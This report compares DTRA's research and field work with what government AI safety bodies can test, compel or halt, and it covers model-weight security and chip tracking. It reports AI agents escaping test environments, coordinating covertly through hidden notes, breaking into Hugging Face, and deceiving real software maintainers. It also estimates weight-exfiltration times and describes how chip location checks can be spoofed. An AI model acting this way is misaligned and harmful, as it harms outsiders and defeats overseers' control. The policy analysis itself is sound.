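DTRA's best-known case of applying research to a field problem involves a bomb. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the story at a press conference on 26 June 2025, four days after American aircraft attacked Iran's nuclear sites (transcript in Iran Watch, 2025).

Caine said that at a briefing in 2009, a DTRA officer saw pictures of a large construction project in the Iranian mountains. This was Fordow, an underground uranium enrichment plant about 60 miles south of Tehran. The officer and a colleague studied the site for more than 15 years, including its rock, ventilation shafts and power supply, the equipment going in and the spoil coming out. Caine said they realised that the United States had no weapon that could destroy the plant, so they began working with industry to develop one.

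The weapon is the GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a 30,000-pound bomb that buries itself before it explodes. Technicians program a delay into each fuse, and a longer delay lets the bomb go deeper. At a steady 1,000 feet per second, an extra tenth of a second would take it another 100 feet down. Rock slows the bomb, so the real calculation is much harder and depends on knowing what lies above the target. Caine said the modelling at one time made the program the country's biggest user of supercomputer hours.

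At Fordow the planners avoided much of the rock by aiming six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. Iran had tried to cover the shafts with concrete in the days before the attack. At each shaft, the first bomb was to break the concrete cap, and the next four were to fall down the shaft and explode inside the plant. The sixth was a spare. Blast and pressure would then travel through the open tunnels and wreck the equipment. The operation used about 125 aircraft and 14 of these bombs (Vergun, 2025, *Defense Agency Contributed Toward Operation Midnight Hammer Success*), 12 of them at Fordow (Lopez, 2025, *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site was 15 years in the making*).

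The dates don't fit Caine's version, which otherwise looks like a perfect case for a joint agency, because the people who knew the target worked for the organisation that had the models and the test tunnels. The U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *Massive Ordnance Penetrator* (2015) puts the first tests in 2004, when DTRA was working with the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *First Massive Ordnance Penetrator Explosive Test Successful* (2007) reports that the first explosive test took place in March 2007 in one of DTRA's tunnels in New Mexico. So the project was about five years old when the officer entered the vault in 2009, and DTRA handed it to the Air Force in February 2010.

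The two officers can't have prompted the bomb's development, but they probably gave an existing weapon a specific target and influenced the later tests and changes, which is still a substantial contribution. By then, though, the Air Force was running and paying for the program, with DTRA in support. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reports that the Air Force dropped five bombs on representative targets in 2016 and 2017 to test one set of modifications. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator (MOP)* lists more tests between 2020 and 2024. For most of the fifteen years, then, DTRA had to share what it knew about Fordow with people outside the agency who were improving the bomb, and apparently it did.

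At a dinner in Baltimore in June 2026, Drew gave basic research some of the credit, telling university scientists that the bombs had survived the shock of penetrating solid rock thanks to work in "laboratories like this one". According to DVIDS, the scientists belong to a DTRA-funded alliance of 17 institutions, led by Johns Hopkins University, that studies materials under extreme conditions. Materials science must have helped somewhere. But most of the bombs at Fordow were meant to fall down a shaft, Drew was talking to people his agency pays, and the published account of his speech mentions no particular discovery that went into the bomb.

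None of this was cooperative threat reduction. Iran didn't consent to the attack, and DTRA supported a combat operation that others carried out. The penetrator shows that long study of a target and a good test range can help an air force, but not how a joint agency performs when it has to work with the owner of the weapons.

### Who decides whether the attack worked

On the day of the attack, Caine told reporters that all three Iranian sites had suffered "extremely severe damage and destruction" (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Hegseth, Caine Laud Success of U.S. Strike on Iran Nuke Sites*). A preliminary report from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's own intelligence service, was then leaked and suggested that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only by months, according to CBS News (2025).

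Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attacked the leaked report at the press conference where Caine told the story of the two officers. He pointed out that its analysts had written it a day and a half after the strikes, had low confidence in it and had not coordinated it with other agencies. He then read out more favourable assessments. The CIA believed Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and Israel's atomic energy commission considered Fordow inoperable. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, spoke of enormous damage, and an Iranian official admitted that the installations were badly damaged.

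Much of this is compatible with the leaked report, which also described severe damage as likely. A country can lose a plant and still restart the work elsewhere within months. The disagreement was over the length of the delay, which the Israeli army's chief of staff put at years. He had a stake in the attack, and the leaked report was based on very little data. None of the statements Hegseth read out mentions how much enriched uranium Iran had left.

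In July 2025 a senior defence official said that the intelligence agencies were still compiling the full assessment (Vergun). The United States then attacked Iran again in Operation Epic Fury, which was under way by the time Hegseth and Caine gave a briefing on 10 March 2026 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service described American work on technology to monitor Iran's nuclear capabilities, including the effects of both operations. It may now be impossible to separate the effects of the two attacks.

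Caine said that the military leaves damage assessment to the intelligence agencies because "we don't grade our own homework". The rule makes particular sense for DTRA, because an agency that has modelled the target, tested the bomb and advised on the attack has a strong motive to believe that the attack worked.

But the separation wasn't complete. Nobody had a camera inside Fordow, so when Caine described how blast had damaged the plant, he relied on "our extensive modeling". Modelling had also been used to choose the weapons and set the fuses. If the same error was in both sets of modelling, the plan and the first account of its success would have been wrong in the same way. That risk was smaller at a Soviet missile silo, where an inspector from the other side could look into the hole.

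### Where the laboratory is the fieldwork

The Biological Threat Reduction Program (BTRP), the part of CTR that worked with 25 countries in 2025, usually has no weapon to destroy. The hazard may be anthrax samples in a poorly locked freezer, or an outbreak that nobody reports for three weeks. Destroying every sample could make it harder for local doctors to identify the next case, so the program tries to make laboratories both safer and better at their job.

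It helps partners move scattered collections of pathogens into fewer, better-guarded places. It also upgrades high-containment laboratories, trains people who then train their colleagues, and helps set up networks for detecting outbreaks, according to the National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020). In 2025 DTRA installed diagnostic equipment at a new training laboratory in Indonesia's defence university.

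Joint research is part of the fieldwork. When American and local scientists study a virus together, the project can train local staff, reveal which strains are circulating and give each side someone to call in an emergency. The National Academies committee argued that natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks require much the same abilities, because doctors and laboratories must detect and contain the disease before anyone knows where it came from.

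In 2020, 22 years after the merger, the National Academies committee told the program to get more scientific expertise on its staff. It wanted a "critical mass of well-trained scientists" from different fields, who would go to conferences and keep up with biotechnology companies. It also suggested hiring outside scientific organisations or setting up an advisory group. The committee gave this advice to a program that should be as likely as any to benefit from sharing an agency, since its research and fieldwork are often the same activity and DTRA also manages almost half a billion dollars a year of chemical and biological research.

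The same National Academies committee urged closer working relationships with the US Army and Navy's overseas laboratories, which have worked mostly on health for more than seven decades. Their American staff often leave after two or three years, but the laboratories stay, and the committee credited this longevity for their close ties with local scientists. They do research and fieldwork in one place without being part of DTRA. BTRP adds a focus on security, such as who can get into the freezer, which health agencies tend to treat as secondary.

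Most of the committee's other recommendations had little to do with research. It wanted a single worldwide authorisation for the program to replace the limits on where it could work. It also wanted staff with diplomatic skills who would listen to partners more than direct them. The committee noted that senior Pentagon officials often didn't know what the program could do, so being part of a large department had not made it well known there.

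The committee considered BTRP "highly effective" for its small share of the defence budget. That judgment deserves some caution because BTRP paid for the study, as the National Academies disclose in its summary. The committee also found that the reduction in threat is difficult to measure and that the usual numbers don't capture it. It cites the Pentagon for one of its examples of success, the early response to Ebola in Guinea in 2014. The advice to hire scientists is more persuasive because it points to a weakness, although most programs would welcome being told they need more staff.

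### Russia's accusations and the Pentagon's name

BTRP once worked in Russia. The National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007) lists Russia alongside Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were developing biological weapons.

The United Nations' disarmament chief told the Security Council in March 2022 that the UN knew of no such weapons program. That November Russia asked the council to set up an investigation. Only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. *Battle Rattle* (2025), by America's Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, reports that CTR has had to deal with false and misleading claims about Pentagon-supported laboratories, including those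 in and around Ukraine.

The burden of proof is on Russia, though an American panel isn't neutral and ten abstentions don't establish the facts. A laboratory that diagnoses dangerous diseases may well keep dangerous pathogens, and one that BTRP supports will have Pentagon money. Both are to be expected if the program is legitimate, so neither is evidence of a weapons program. Evidence would be something like producing pathogens in large quantities or working on ways to spread them through the air as a weapon. Russia has not convinced the council with evidence of this kind, and no UN body has reported finding any. Russian officials had also seen the program at work in their own country, which makes it harder to believe that they misunderstood it.

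Still, the accusation is easier to make against a defence ministry than against a health ministry. According to the National Academies, some partners are at times sceptical of the American military presence and may, in some places, be more comfortable with UN agencies. Governments also withhold information for other reasons. A country that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourists, so it may not tell even the World Health Organization.

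Because of its military sponsorship, BTRP can also talk to foreign armies, which run laboratories and worry about biological attack, as one military organisation to another. The committee thought the State Department's similar program was less able to do this. A Pentagon program may also be able to draw on security funds when a foreign aid budget is short.

Putting BTRP inside DTRA also makes it easier to portray partner laboratories as part of an American military campaign. DTRA's financial report for 2025 describes renovating a laboratory in Thailand and also quotes Caine's praise for the agency's knowledge of buried targets. A scientist in a partner country who looks up the sponsor will find both. In March 2026, DTRA helped present a plan for deterring biological attacks that included CTR. Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*,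 quotes the responsible assistant secretary's warning that countries using biological weapons "will regret their choice". He was addressing attackers, and the plan gives CTR the modest job of limiting their access to expertise and data, but people who want to portray the laboratories as military can now quote an official document.

Nobody has measured how much cooperation the program loses because of this. Twenty-five countries accepted its help in 2025, so it doesn't deter everyone. That count leaves out governments that never asked for help, and it doesn't show how much the partners withheld.

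### One agency that does both, and one that does only research

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent agency within the Energy Department, maintains America's nuclear warheads. It also removes dangerous nuclear material from other countries and pays for research on detecting it. Unlike DTRA, it funds that research and fieldwork from a single appropriation, worth $2.37 billion in 2026. NNSA's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* contains proposed wording that would let the agency keep the money until it is spent. A detector that went from the laboratory to a border post would still move between programs, but its funding could come from the same appropriation and would have no fixed expiry date.

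The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| NNSA nonproliferation, $ million | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 808.8 | 819.0 |
| Reducing and removing nuclear material | 328.0 | 265.8 |
| Guarding material and stopping smuggling | 525.3 | 390.6 |
| Counterterrorism and emergency response | 531.5 | 685.6 |

The two programs that resemble CTR would together lose 23 percent, almost the same as the cut the administration wants for CTR itself, while research would grow slightly. A common appropriation doesn't seem to have protected this kind of fieldwork any better than DTRA's separate accounts. If the emergency teams also count as fieldwork, the total for all three field programs would fall by only 3 percent. NNSA says part of the cut reflects extra money from 2026 that the anti-smuggling program still has to use.

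NNSA does build tools before it needs them. It has mobile facilities for handling uranium and plutonium, and plans to use them in a small international exercise in 2027. It also plans to ship a mobile melting system to Norway to dilute the country's remaining highly enriched uranium. These systems serve much the same purpose as the hydrolysis system that DTRA paid for before Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

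Most of the scientists work in the national laboratories that NNSA oversees, such as Los Alamos. NNSA's program for guarding nuclear material works through 11 of these laboratories. They also do much of NNSA's research, so a physicist who works on detecting plutonium may have colleagues who go abroad to collect it. Edgewood worked the same way on the Syrian system. In both cases, research and fieldwork are closely connected inside a laboratory, one level below the agency whose director is supposed to bring them together.

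The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), by contrast, funds ambitious research and prototypes, then relies on the armed services or private companies to turn them into something people use. It has no treaty inspectors and no program for dismantling other countries' weapons. The risk is that a good prototype goes unused because the service that might buy it has other priorities.

DTRA faces the same danger, since it also hands over much of what it develops, including the penetrator and the hydrolysis system. DARPA could have sponsored either up to the handover, but it couldn't have paid to convert and run the Cape Ray. Having CTR in the same agency as the research may have saved some time on that work.

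A research-only agency also has more freedom to fail. If a DARPA prototype doesn't work, the main loss is usually money, but when CTR's plant at Votkinsk fell through, Russia still had rocket motors to get rid of. An agency that does both research and fieldwork has to know which of its projects it can treat as experiments.

### A cobalt source leaves Guatemala

In May 2026 a team from Los Alamos removed part of a disused cancer treatment machine from a facility in Guatemala. The machine came from the United States and contained cobalt-60, a highly radioactive metal that thieves could use in a "dirty bomb", an explosive that scatters radioactive material. NNSA (2026) announced the removal on 27 August.

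The Los Alamos team secured the source in a package made for transporting such material, and DTRA brought it back to the United States for storage. Guatemala's energy ministry and its radioactive waste centre helped with transport, logistics and security. So two agencies in different departments handled the packing and the shipment without having to merge. NNSA does both research and fieldwork, but it still used DTRA's transport.

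This was an easy case in some ways. The host was willing, the machine was no longer in use, and the teams could plan the move in advance. The account also comes from one of the participants, in a press release that omits the cost and how long the two agencies took to arrange the job. Cooperation may be much slower when both agencies are busy, or when the work is urgent and neither wants to pay. Still, the case shows that routine removals don't require a single agency.

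### Which comparisons are fair

NNSA's removals and CTR's nuclear security work can be compared on cost and on the time from first request to final shipment. Both deal with radioactive material and need the host's consent, and in Guatemala the two agencies handled the same source. DTRA's research directorate can reasonably be compared with DARPA on how many prototypes go into use. DARPA is of little use for judging CTR, because it doesn't have to persuade a Russian town to accept a plant.

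Fordow and a demolished silo shouldn't be counted together. The silo's owner agreed to give it up and let inspectors confirm that it was gone. Iran did neither with Fordow, and a year later the United States was still working on ways to find out what was left.

CTR also allows a before-and-after comparison, because it ran for seven years before the merger that created DTRA. The failed plants at Krasnoyarsk and Votkinsk both began in that period, but the better management that GAO noticed dates only from 2003, about five years after the merger, so the merger evidently didn't fix the problems quickly. Russia's finances, laws and attitude to American help were changing over the same years, however, so one can't isolate the merger's effect.

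No comparison can show how DTRA's projects would have gone if the agency had been split in two. NNSA and DARPA differ from it in their work, their budgets and the laws they operate under, and three agencies are far too few to average those differences out. The public record is also skewed, because agencies announce the bomb that exploded on time and the cobalt that arrived safely, but there is no record of a tool that was never built because nobody told a researcher about the problem it would have solved. A log of reachback questions would be better evidence than any of these stories, especially if it recorded how long each answer took and whether the question changed anyone's research. DTRA could show the log to Congress while keeping it secret from the public.

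## What government AI safety bodies can do now

No government has an equivalent of DTRA for AI. Several have bodies that test advanced models, and a few have officials who can demand documents, fine a developer or order it to withdraw a product. But as of early December 2026, the company running a dangerous system would have to be the one to switch it off.

### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute gives it powers of its own. Developers let it test their models, often before release, and they can refuse. The institute can publish what it finds or warn ministers, but it can't delay a launch. The British government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill that might change this.

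The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, works in much the same way. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, and the center leads the evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The center depends on such agreements because it can't require companies to share their models.

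In 2026 the Trump administration added a second route, led by the security agencies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, directs officials to develop classified tests of models' skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body.

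The developer of a covered model may give the government up to 30 days of early access but doesn't have to, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he didn't want anything to hinder America's lead over China. Some people in the industry had expected a longer review, according to PBS.

Officials presented the finished framework to the main companies on 4 August and don't plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes it based on reports and people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they are state of the art and a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight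 models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it. That could be a serious restriction, since companies often use their models internally before release. But officials reportedly want models as close to launch as possible. By then a company may have been running earlier versions for months without the government seeing any of them.

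### Laws that compel

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest standing powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents. The Office can demand documents from a developer. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.

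The Office can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act calls these requests, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or recall under these powers is known so far.

The act gives the Office no right to search a developer's premises to check a model. But if the same company makes both a model and a finished AI system built on it, such as a chatbot, the act's 2024 text gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that system. These can include entering business premises without notice.

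Even a recall would only take the model off the European market. The developer would still have the weights and could keep running the model in a data centre in Texas. The act also largely exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, which is when several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

American states have focused on collecting information. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

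New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm also reports that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. None of these measures gives a state engineers to send to a company in trouble.

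### How Washington stopped two models for 18 days

In the clearest case of a government halting a leading model, the United States used an older export law. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

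The US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 under a provision for interim controls on emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to both models (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, 2026). The order covered only foreigners, so the shutdown for Americans seems to have been a side effect, presumably because the company couldn't quickly determine which users were foreign. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June in a second letter (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

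According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the first letter had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one. This lets the government use the power quickly, but it also lets one department take a model away from users around the world before other agencies can check its reasons.

This was regulatory authority, because Anthropic switched off the models itself and kept them. On paper, the 2018 act goes further and lets officials search for and seize controlled items when they suspect an illegal export. Those items could perhaps include a hard drive containing model weights, though officials are not known to have used the power on an AI model. Because the power exists to stop illegal exports, it would not help with a model that was misbehaving inside its developer's own data centre.

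### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary.

The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, partly to make sure that the models don't break into other people's systems. They also promised that an internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring works, and that an independent board committee would receive both sets of findings.

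The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards themselves. The accord's auditors will work for the companies they check, unlike CTR's auditors, who worked for the government that had paid for the equipment they were checking.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have the board committees meet by the same day. So it's too early to judge whether the accord has changed anything.

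On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Its recommendations are due 120 days later, in mid-February 2027. In the meantime, it has asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects, including "model control and accountability".

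Much of the Force's work concerns how the government learns that something has gone wrong. It will examine how agencies learn of breaches and how they could respond better, including under their existing authority, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require companies to report such incidents. Michael is to build the reporting system. But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

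The Force's first case shows how it works without powers of its own. Between May and August, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The government turned to the company for help even though the website was its own. Clayton said that the government told Anthropic to "get in there" and help the affected organisations patch their systems, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

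That instruction presumably had more force because of who else is on the committee. Ferguson's agency can demand documents and take companies to court. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor has said officials won't just wait for companies to report on themselves, though he mostly pointed to outside audits and existing liability law.

On 5 November, the Justice Department also announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the FBI among its members. The June executive order had already directed the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026). The FBI can enter an office and seize computers if it has a warrant, but getting a warrant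 requires evidence of a crime, and an AI agent that gets out of a test by accident may not provide any.

The table sets these powers side by side. "Voluntary" means that the developer can refuse.

| | Test a model | Compel information | Enter premises | Order a halt | Act on the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, used | No | No | No | Only in its own tests |
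| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary, used | No | No | No | Only in its own tests |
| NSA-led federal review | Voluntary | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Legal, no known use | Legal, no known use | Legal for some AI systems, no known use | Legal, no known use | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Legal: reports in California, audits in Illinois, New York from 2027 | No | No | No |
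| US export controls | No | Legal | Legal, no known use on a model | Used in June 2026 | Seizure only, no known use on a model |
| Accord and Super Intelligence Force | Voluntary, by outside auditors | Under study | No | No | No |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity evaluation of the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

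Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. So Hugging Face spent the week after the attack ended dealing with an intruder whose owner, OpenAI, apparently didn't know it was involved.

Nolan reports second-hand that OpenAI researchers, speaking at a security conference in August, traced the trouble back to early May. Agents struggling with their assigned tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partial methods of attack and divided up the work.

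If this is right, the warning signs were on OpenAI's own systems for about two months before the attack. OpenAI's staff had access to the repository and seem to have missed them. A government inspector with the same access might have noticed them, but only if the inspector knew what to look for.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR has no legal powers, so it could presumably examine only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

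The known government response came after the agents had stopped. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. At the end of that month, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Some agency may also have helped the two companies privately.

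On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, having decided for itself what to stop.

Few of the powers in the table would have made much difference in July. The federal review is for models that are nearly ready to launch, and its framework didn't exist then. The EU's enforcement powers began three weeks after the attack and mostly don't cover testing before release. An export licence controls who gets access to a model but doesn't cover what its agents do during an evaluation.

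California's reporting law was in force but fits the case badly. As enacted in 2025, most of its definition of a critical safety incident involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in caused none of these as far as anyone knows. One clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A legal dispute over that condition could outlast the 15 days OpenAI would have had to file a report.

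### When a government's own test reaches real people

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Nolan.

The agents created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real software projects. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and weren't separate incidents. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service.

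The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Testing this way is reasonable because safeguards may mask what a model could do for someone who removed them. But it also removes two of the barriers that keep a test from harming outsiders. The researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

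Private testers have had similar trouble. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during an evaluation because an outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment. The model then broke into another company's system and made changes there. Better configuration alone would not have prevented the British institute's incident, though, because the institute had chosen to connect its models to the internet.

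A body that only tests models therefore needs some operational ability, at least to control its own experiments. Someone has to watch the agents while they run and be able to cut them off within minutes. The institute is now building network controls and real-time monitoring to catch this kind of behaviour earlier. DTRA's weapons scientists can set off a bomb in the agency's own tunnel in New Mexico, but the institute ran its test on a network it shared with the public.

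Fieldwork also requires deciding who is responsible for any damage. Before American contractors worked on missiles in Russia, the two governments had agreed in writing who would handle third-party claims. By contrast, the institute's agents tried to deceive software maintainers who had not agreed to anything.

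## What an AI safety body could secure, inspect or shut down

DTRA's teams help other governments guard their weapons, detect smuggled material, inspect sites, destroy what the owner gives up and respond to emergencies. Each of these tasks has a rough counterpart in AI. Some of the tools needed for AI are ordinary, such as a guarded room. Others don't exist yet and may never exist, mainly because an AI model is a file, while DTRA mostly deals with physical objects.

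### A silo and a file

An SS-18 missile silo is a hole in a known place that satellites can photograph. To replace one that the Nunn-Lugar program had destroyed, Russia would have had to dig another, which satellites could also have photographed.

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, its weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number at hundreds of billions to trillions. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Over a link of 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres, the copying time is:

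8,000 gigabits ÷ 25 gigabits per second = 320 seconds

That is a little over five minutes. An ordinary fast connection of one gigabit per second would need about two hours and 13 minutes. Real transfers are somewhat slower, and a model that uses two bytes per weight would take twice as long. At the higher speed, someone could make 22 successive copies in just under two hours, and no satellite would detect the copying.

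A copy does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable chips, and inspectors have a better chance of controlling chips than the file because chips are physical objects. But this works mainly against people who need thousands of chips. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the one-terabyte file. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, which most hobbyists couldn't afford but a criminal gang could.

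### Securing the weights

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, so the most useful protection comes before the theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Security varies a lot between developers. Some have committed to protecting their weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

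The most detailed plan for better security is the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, the weights stay in a "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building that runs only approved code. The enclave connects to the company's internal network, which has no connection to the outside world, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Each company would choose its own limit. At one megabit per second, copying the one-terabyte file out would take about 93 days, but the link could still carry roughly 20,000 words of the model's answers every second.

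The enclaves can't connect directly to each other, so a company training one model across several sites would need staff to carry large data transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make such training impractical.

Companies could build the guarded rooms and isolated networks now, but the chips aren't ready. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of the protection depends on the computer's main processor, and the commercial designs aren't meant to resist physical attacks. Chipmakers need years to add such protections, which is partly why the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also lists hardware protection for weights as a research priority, because someone who stole a model's weights could remove its safeguards and redistribute it.

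CTR paid for better security at Russian warhead storage sites when Russia was short of money. The richest AI developers can afford their own guards, but they can't buy some forms of protection. The National Security Agency's certified encryption devices and a program that supplies trusted chips are available only to the government and its contractors. It's also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign spy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects developers to need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies at the highest levels. An AI version of this part of CTR would probably give large developers expertise and access, and smaller ones money as well.

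The first version of the draft standard contains no measures designed specifically for a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend. That gap matters a great deal after the incidents of 2026. The draft does treat a model that tries to copy itself off the developer's computers as a kind of insider threat, and many of the defences against spies should help against it.

### Finding the chips

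CTR gives border police radiation detectors, but AI chips don't give off a telltale signal, so officials have to rely on sales records, visits and messages from the chips themselves. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) gives one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because investigators see only the schemes they catch.

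Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Feldgoise and two colleagues had studied whether five kinds of location check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks passed.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A chip in Shanghai therefore can't appear to be in Singapore if the server is in Singapore.

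Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. Feldgoise still considers ping-based checks seriously limited and wants inspectors to follow up on the results. One weakness is that the server recognises a chip by a secret key stored on it, so a smuggler who extracts the key could use it to answer pings from Singapore while the chip goes elsewhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

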